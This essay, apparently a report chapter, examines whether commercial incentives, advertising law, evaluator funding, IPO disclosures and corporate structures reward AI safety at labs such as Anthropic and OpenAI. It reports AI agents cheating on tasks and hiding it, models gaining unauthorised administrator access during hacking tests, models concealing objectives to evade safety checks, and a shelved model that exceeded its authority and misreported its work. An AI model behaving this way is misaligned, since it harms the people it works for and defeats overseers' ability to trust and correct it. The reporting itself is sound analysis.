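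Tool vendors usually mean security. Gray Swan, which sells defensive software as well as attack testing, offers businesses "ironclad protection" and help in preparing for insurance and regulation. Its own public competitions are a good reason to doubt that anything in this field is ironclad. In the one that ended in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 157,308 succeeded. (The targets were the models, not Gray Swan's defensive software.)

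Some vendors use the language of catastrophic risk to describe much smaller problems. Fortune (2026) reported that White Circle, a Paris start-up, had raised $11 million to stop models from going rogue in the workplace. Its software checks a model's inputs and outputs against each customer's own policies. Customers may badly need this, but a chatbot that breaks company policy is a much less serious problem than a system that escapes human control.

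Frontier labs worry openly about catastrophe, but they also tend to sell safety as reliability. An Anthropic information sheet for businesses says that the decisions of advanced models are becoming more complex and "potentially opaque", and presents the company's research as a way to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Faculty made the same argument in 2019.

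Customers also experience safety measures as interruptions. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared what they told customers. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

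A fall in interventions could mean better safeguards or weaker ones. Suppose a filter used to block 100 requests a day, of which ten were dangerous, and now blocks 15. If those 15 include all ten dangerous requests, the filter has become much more precise. If they include only two, it now misses eight that it used to stop. The advertised figure is an 85% drop in both cases, and a customer whose legitimate questions now go through will be equally pleased with either filter.

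### Whether buyers pay more for it

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues ran an experiment in which people shopped online with their own money. When the search results clearly showed how well each shop protected privacy, some participants paid a little more to buy from a shop that protected it better. This suggests that poor information may hide some of the demand for safety, although the products were not AI and a privacy rating is much easier to understand than the risk that an agent will misbehave.

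Businesses buying AI seem to put other goals ahead of safety. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). Futurum also says buyers increasingly care about reliability and security, so they may treat these as requirements rather than measures of success.

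Competition from cheaper models limits how much extra a careful lab can charge. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, as calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential", meaning that it threatens the labs' survival as businesses. When customers are ready to leave over price, a lab can charge them extra for safety only if they notice it.

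### Penalties for false claims

Buyers who can't check a claim may still rely on it if the law punishes companies for lying. The best-known American case about the accuracy of generative AI involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. At least four large Texas hospitals used its software to summarise patients' records for staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model made up.

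In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. He said the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what such figures meant and how it had calculated them whenever it advertised them.

Those explanations matter because a hospital would struggle to test the claim itself. To be 95% confident that the severe error rate was below one in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. It would also need to know what Pieces counted as severe, because an invented allergy could be dangerous for one patient and make no difference to another.

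The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought similar cases soon afterwards. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv, which sold AI security scanners to schools and, according to the commission, had exaggerated how well they detected weapons. Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. In December it acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition as free of racial and gender bias. The commission alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In a test on ordinary writing, the tool had been 53% accurate, little better than chance.

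These cases give companies a reason to be careful with specific claims. They may also encourage vague ones, because American courts generally treat broad praise of one's own product as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. A company therefore takes more legal risk by publishing an error rate, which could be wrong, than by calling itself "responsible". So the law may discourage the claims that would help buyers most. An order like the one for Pieces reduces this problem, because the company can keep using a number as long as it shows where the number came from.

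### Safetywashing

An accurate claim can also mislead. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability gains or weak measures as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studies how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, make this possible. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model, do no extra safety work and announce that safety has improved.

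The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They adjusted the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to combine them into a single capability score, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

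Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which, when no models tie, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones give about zero, and opposite ones give −100%.

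| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
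| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when a question lacks the necessary information | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as those tests tracked each other on average. The benchmarks' correlations with the amount of computing used in training were similarly high, so a company could have improved its scores just by spending more on computing.

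More capable models do better on TruthfulQA because they know more facts and so fall for fewer misconceptions. ETHICS rewards a model for recognising what is wrong, which is different from refraining from it. The negative correlations are more useful to a customer because they mean more capable models did worse. A company that upgraded to a more capable model might have got one that agreed more readily with its staff when they were mistaken.

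The choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In a simple version, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model scores much better. Ren and colleagues found that language models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

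This can happen without companies intending it. BBQ, the bias test in the table, includes a second set of questions, used only for comparison, whose answers are clear from the text. Results on this set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety measure.

A safety improvement can still be valuable if it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, patients benefit whether or not anyone meant to make it safer. The objection is that the company takes credit for safety work when the improvement would have come with the next model anyway.

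The correlations also depend on which models the researchers compared. If the labs with the most computing power also did the most safety training, even a good measure of safety training would correlate with capability. Separating the two would require comparing versions of the same model with and without the training. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for current agents.

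Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good. Most of the bias tests they checked had low correlations, which is to the credit of fairness research, but a test can be independent of capability and still have almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A buyer concerned about that risk has to ask what the benchmark measures, as well as whether a bigger model would score higher.

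### Comparing how often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that a buyer could use. It reports results from 17 benchmarks and lists four catastrophic risks, including loss of control, separately from five general ones. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and uses 25 scenarios, each repeated several times.

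*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone. An employer would see a completed task and might not learn about the missing file until the other team complained.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
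|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer shouldn't put much weight on the ranking of the best models. The scenarios also give agents an incentive to cheat, which may be rare in routine work. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how an agent will behave in a particular office.

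Other tests can produce very different results. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Models also rank differently depending on the danger being tested. Google's newest models were among the best in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions from attackers, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. A company whose agents read email from strangers might sensibly choose a different model from a company whose agents work unsupervised on its own files.

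Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This is plausible because developers already compete over public rankings. But they may train models to do well on the test without making them more trustworthy elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this, so outsiders can study the published results but can't repeat the tests.

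They therefore have to trust Gray Swan, which has its own interests. It pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private testing to AI developers. When it announced a $40 million investment, Gray Swan boasted that frontier labs were customers and named it in the documents they publish with new models. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Kolter is also on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first. None of this shows that the results are biased, and running the tests probably required knowledge of frontier models. But a buyer with a lot at stake should check whether a second tester reaches similar results.

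### Who pays the evaluators

Finance has had a similar problem with climate risk. Investment managers have to tell regulators how exposed they are to it, and they often buy the estimates from private companies. Mercure and Abrams (2026) argue in *The Profitable Market for Climate Risk-Washing* that these companies are drawn towards estimates that keep their clients out of trouble. There is no agreed method, the calculations are usually secret, and a client who dislikes an estimate can go to another company. This could happen even if every analyst were honest, because companies whose methods happen to give comfortable results would still win more clients.

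AI evaluation has all three of these features to some degree. One remedy is for evaluators to disclose who funds them. Transluce, a non-profit that OpenAI chose as one of its assessors in November, does this in unusual detail. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received nothing from AI companies in 2025, but donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. The donors have no editorial control, but if much of their wealth is in their employers' shares, a damaging evaluation could reduce what they can give.

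Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties are common among the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. Many of them depend on the same few philanthropists, and staff move between evaluators, labs and donors. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds large gaps in the forum's standard on conflicts of interest. For example, its employment check doesn't cover someone who recently left the lab or is waiting to hear about a job there. The standard also can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time if its evaluation is harsh.

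Bak-Coleman is hostile to the whole enterprise and calls the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "crank" claim. The objections to the standard don't depend on that view. They arguably matter more if the danger is real, because more people would then rely on the evaluations.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have stronger legal protection than customers. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, and investors can sue if it contains a false or misleading statement about something important. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

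Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, addresses safety on its first page. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Most of it covers ordinary business problems, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, but Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledges this concern among its own staff. The company also says autonomous systems might "take harmful actions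 independently and at scale without human intervention".

Some of the warnings describe past incidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. These details are more informative than a general warning because the organisations involved could contradict them.

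The filing also describes risks that could make Anthropic's safety claims harder to verify. The company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also says that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

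Anthropic nonetheless plans to rely on its models even more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the company, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors without this. So the company tells investors that its commercial success depends on handing more of its research to systems it may become less able to check.

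Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. This supports Trout's view that ordinary insurance won't deal with the largest risks. It also means investors can't treat an insurer's willingness to cover Anthropic as evidence that the company is safe.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

Nolan and Mills both found the warnings extraordinary, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". The filing mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Anthropic also understates how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

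The two reactions are compatible, because the filing is alarming compared with Meta's prospectus but restrained compared with Amodei's public statements. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

The document's legal purpose explains some of the restraint. American rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares a risky investment, but not to estimate the danger to everyone else. Specific warnings also help protect a company from shareholders who later say it misled them, so lawyers have good reason to include every serious possibility but little reason to explain how likely each one is. A reader can learn from the filing that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, but not whether it puts the chance at one in ten or one in ten thousand.

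An article on the website The State of AI argues that the warnings still deserve more weight than earlier ones, because Anthropic could now face legal claims over what it says. For years, talking about existential risk did Anthropic little harm and helped it stand out as the careful lab. The argument is fair for the facts in the filing, such as the unauthorised access, but it applies less to the warning about humanity, since nobody is likely to sue a company for being too pessimistic.

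Companies that don't describe themselves as safety companies usually write about AI more narrowly. In its annual reports from before it bought Faculty, Accenture describes AI mainly as a commercial and legal risk. It warns that AI may replace work that clients now pay consultants to do, and that faulty or biased output could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. The owner of Grok and X has warned investors that changing laws on privacy, content, young users and safety could bring fines or drive away customers. A consultancy has less reason than a frontier lab to discuss extinction, but its investors learn less about what might go wrong with the models it relies on.

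### False claims to investors

Regulators have punished companies for misleading investors about AI, mostly in cases about simple facts. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Delphia had falsely said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help.

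A few months later, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did it by hand.

An investigator can settle such cases by finding out who typed in the orders. It would be much harder to prove that a lab had lied about how well aligned its models were, especially if the lab had already warned that it was losing the ability to measure this. The law is therefore most useful for the parts of a safety claim that can be checked against records, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, what they found and whether it hid an incident.

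### What investors do with the warnings

Financial analysts tend to treat the dangers of AI as ordinary business risks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes plays down the "science-fiction" version of rogue AI and treats it as an operational risk that grows as agents gain more access, and that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower sales or a loss of customers' trust. Rolfes adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so the company has more to lose than most from a visible failure. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a five-part scorecard. Revenue quality carried the most weight, and no part had safety in its name, though governance counted for a fifth of the score.

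This is reasonable for an investor, and it gives Anthropic a real incentive to avoid scandals. But because of limited liability, share prices can't reflect how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if all went well. A 1% chance of ordinary bankruptcy lowers its value to $99, and so does a 1% chance of human extinction. Even an investor who accepted Amodei's highest estimate, 25%, could rationally pay up to $75.

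Nor would that investor have much reason to prefer a safer lab. If a competitor caused the catastrophe, Anthropic's shares would be worthless too.

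## Cases in which safety cost a company business

Investors have little reason to prefer a safer lab, so a lab's safety depends largely on whether its managers care about safety for its own sake. Most of what a company does is poor evidence of whether they do. If a bank will pay for an agent monitor, a company that fears catastrophe and a company that only wants the bank's money will both build one. The two will act differently only when safety costs more than it earns.

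Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab would put safety ahead of profit. Seeing it sell monitors shouldn't change that estimate, because committed and purely commercial labs would both sell them. Now suppose the lab turns down a large contract for safety reasons. If 60% of committed labs would do this and only 10% of commercial ones, the chance that this lab is committed rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. But commercial labs might also refuse for the publicity. If 40% of them would, the chance rises only to 60%.

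What a sacrifice shows about a company's commitment to safety depends on how much the company gave up, who else bore the losses, and how well profit alone would explain the decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

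That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the reasons Amodei gave in emails to the department. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

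On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

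The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which was small next to the $47 billion in annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by the time it first filed to go public, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. The designation threatened much more revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the dispute meant for them.

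Hegseth made the threat before Amodei refused, so the larger sum better measures what Anthropic was willing to risk. But Amodei may not have fully believed the threat. At the same meeting, Hegseth had raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic probably hoped to lose only the contract.

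Trade associations told the court that their member companies had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its place there.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge doubted that this distrust was genuine. On 4 March, a day after signing the designation, the department was still negotiating, and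 one of its officials wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. At the May hearing, both judges in the majority had stressed how unpredictable the technology is. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is awkward for Anthropic, which had cited much the same unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

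The reasoning in the two decisions conflicts, but both can stand for now because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Other suppliers can see that they may lose far more than one contract if they refuse the Pentagon. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), but a smaller company might not have survived it.

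### Did the refusal pay?

There is little evidence that the refusal won Anthropic customers, although it may have won some. The customers who contacted Anthropic expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and the judge's account of the effects on its business mentions none who came because they admired the refusal. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or buy elsewhere. Anthropic did prosper after the dispute. SAN reports that investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. But it was also releasing better models, and the California court had suspended the government's measures on 26 March, before they could do most of their damage.

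The best commercial explanation is probably recruitment. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic could also have feared that its brand would suffer if Claude killed the wrong people. Suppliers in many industries refuse to sell a product for a purpose it isn't fit for. This explains the limit on weapons quite well, but the limit on surveillance less well, because Anthropic was partly worried that Claude would be too good at surveillance.

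None of these benefits was certain, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars for them. The refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that its managers will sometimes give up business for a principle.

That principle was not, strictly speaking, the prevention of catastrophe. Amodei did write about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and a government that could watch everyone might be very hard to remove. But both limits concerned what people might do with a model that worked as intended, or what might happen if they relied on it too much, rather than a model that resists human control. A lab could keep its limit on surveillance and still release a model with a dangerous hidden aim, perhaps because it sincerely believed the model was safe.

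The refusal may also have made little difference. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Even if Anthropic had kept both the contract and its limits, it could not have enforced the limits, because it could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

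OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is much more relevant to catastrophic risk, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October.

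*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Together, these faults are worse than either alone, because an employer can't undo a mistake that the model has hidden.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Customers still had other new models to use, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI therefore lost about a month of whatever extra sales the better model would have brought, plus any training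 work it could not reuse. Customers who wanted a more independent agent also had to wait, though they might not have been happy with this one.

Profit could easily explain the decision. Businesses don't want agents that exceed their authority and then mislead them about it, which is Faculty's argument in its simplest form. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and a second accident would have come just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

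But customers buy models with similar faults. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both cheated in more than half the runs of Gray Swan's test, and their developers still sell them. Few customers could have detected a modest decline in honesty, at least at first, so OpenAI might have made more money by releasing the model. On balance, OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence than Anthropic's refusal that a lab is willing to sacrifice profit, but better evidence that a lab's alignment tests can stop a release.

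Whether stopping it made anyone safer depends on what OpenAI did next. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's comparison, which is encouraging. But a lab can also pass a test by trying repeatedly. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a lab trains three versions without fixing the underlying problem. If the lab releases the first version that passes, the chance that it releases a dangerous model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A company that withholds a model could reassure outsiders by explaining what it changed before the next one, as well as publishing the new scores.

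### Safeguards that interrupt the customer

Companies also give up business when their safeguards annoy people. In the September releases that Axios compared, OpenAI told customers to expect interruptions, while Anthropic advertised fewer. OpenAI also said that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first offered the model's most powerful abilities in that area only to trusted testers.

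Anthropic was relaxing safeguards that had been strict enough to make customers complain about the first versions of Mythos and Fable. It had already accepted some of the drawbacks that OpenAI was now warning its own customers about, so it would be too simple to say that OpenAI had chosen safety and Anthropic had chosen sales.

Fewer interventions may also be a real improvement, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 of these but also wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of its interventions would be mistakes. A better filter could cut interventions by 85%, the figure Anthropic advertised for medical and biological questions, and still catch the same 95 dangerous requests, by stopping fewer harmless ones.

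Interruptions can harm safety as well as sales, because a biologist whose work is stopped several times a day may move to a supplier with weaker safeguards or find a way round the filter. But buyers can't tell from the advertised figure alone whether Anthropic's new safeguards are better or just weaker.

False alarms mostly affect doctors, biologists and security engineers with good reasons for asking, while a missed attack would mostly harm strangers, who can't complain to the lab in advance. Labs therefore face more commercial pressure to reduce false alarms than missed attacks, even when both matter.

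Anthropic found a way to reduce one conflict between safety and sales. It originally required business customers to let it store their data for safety monitoring. In September it introduced a system that would let it monitor the safety of their use without storing the data. OpenAI had recently previewed something very similar. If these systems work, the labs can watch for misuse without losing customers that insist on privacy.

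Profit can explain both companies' September announcements. OpenAI needed to reassure governments after the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus and wanted satisfied customers. Axios expected both to keep alternating between optimism and caution, so a single month is too short a period for a buyer to judge either company.

### The price of a delay

OpenAI lost about a month, but a longer delay could be very expensive. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released in the previous six months. It also warned that precautions could slow it relative to its competitors.

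The 80% figure overstates the cost of a delay, because many customers would have used an older model if the new one had been late. The loss is the extra business the new model would have attracted, plus any customers who left for a competitor in the meantime. A lab that releases a model every few weeks would lose fairly little by skipping one, but much more by pausing for half a year, since by then most of what it sold would be out of date.

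In the earlier example, a company worth $400 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 billion catastrophe. Suppose three more months of safety work would halve that chance, but each month of delay would cost the company $1 billion in profit. Because the company can't lose more than it is worth, waiting would reduce its expected loss by only 0.5% of $400 billion, or $2 billion. That is less than the $3 billion in lost profit, so a purely commercial company would release the model. Waiting would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5% of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion, so society would be better off if the company waited.

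Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet voluntarily held back a finished model for long enough to lose a large share of its customers. Such a delay would be much better evidence than anything in September, because profit could not explain it. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident may come closest, but that accident was public, which gave OpenAI commercial reasons to be careful.

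PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed its prospectus a few weeks after Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models. A company can want a shared slowdown and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself. But calling for a shared slowdown loses a company little business unless competitors agree to it, so the essay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up on its own.

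### Structures meant to let a company forgo profit

Anthropic has tried to arrange its ownership so that shareholders can't force it to put profit first. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must consider its public purpose and the people its conduct affects as well as profit, but they can decide how much weight to give each. A director could fulfill this duty and still decide that a quick release would benefit humanity most.

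The division of votes matters more, because it determines who can replace the directors. Anthropic set out five classes of shares in its October filing:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
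| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. If Anthropic delayed a model for six months and its shares fell by half, investors could sell, but they could not vote out the directors the Trust had chosen. They could replace the rest of the board only if the founders agreed. In a conventional company with one vote per share, shareholders could replace the whole board.

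These arrangements permit managers to forgo profit but may not make them do so. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law article about Anthropic and OpenAI, Weiss argues that formal control is only part of the control that matters. A frontier lab constantly needs money and computing power, so whoever supplies them has influence even without a vote. This is a good reason not to dismiss the partners who hold Anthropic's Class N shares. They can't elect anyone, but a trustee might still give in to one of them if the company would otherwise fail.

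Weiss also doubts that outsiders will always make better decisions. Trustees and the directors they appoint may care more about the public than the founders do, but they usually know less about the technology. If engineers tell them that a model is safe, they may be unable to check. Financial independence protects against reckless releases driven by greed, but not against those that result from mistakes.

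Being a benefit corporation may make little difference. Weiss points out that directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly claim it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely question such decisions. A conventional company could have justified refusing the Pentagon's terms as a way to protect its reputation. The legal form would matter most for a decision that no one could defend as profitable, such as an indefinite pause.

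OpenAI's history supports Weiss's scepticism. In 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit that controlled it. By late 2024 it was trying to change this structure, and a $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on removing the cap. When it completed the restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit kept control, but investors received ordinary shares, apparently without a cap. Investors had no formal right to rewrite OpenAI's structure, but their funding evidently gave them considerable influence over it.

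When Anthropic created its Trust in 2023, it allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and counts the founders' 50.1%, neither the founders nor the investors can use it without support from the other group. That would protect the Trust from impatient investors, but much less from founders who have changed their minds and can persuade some investors to agree.

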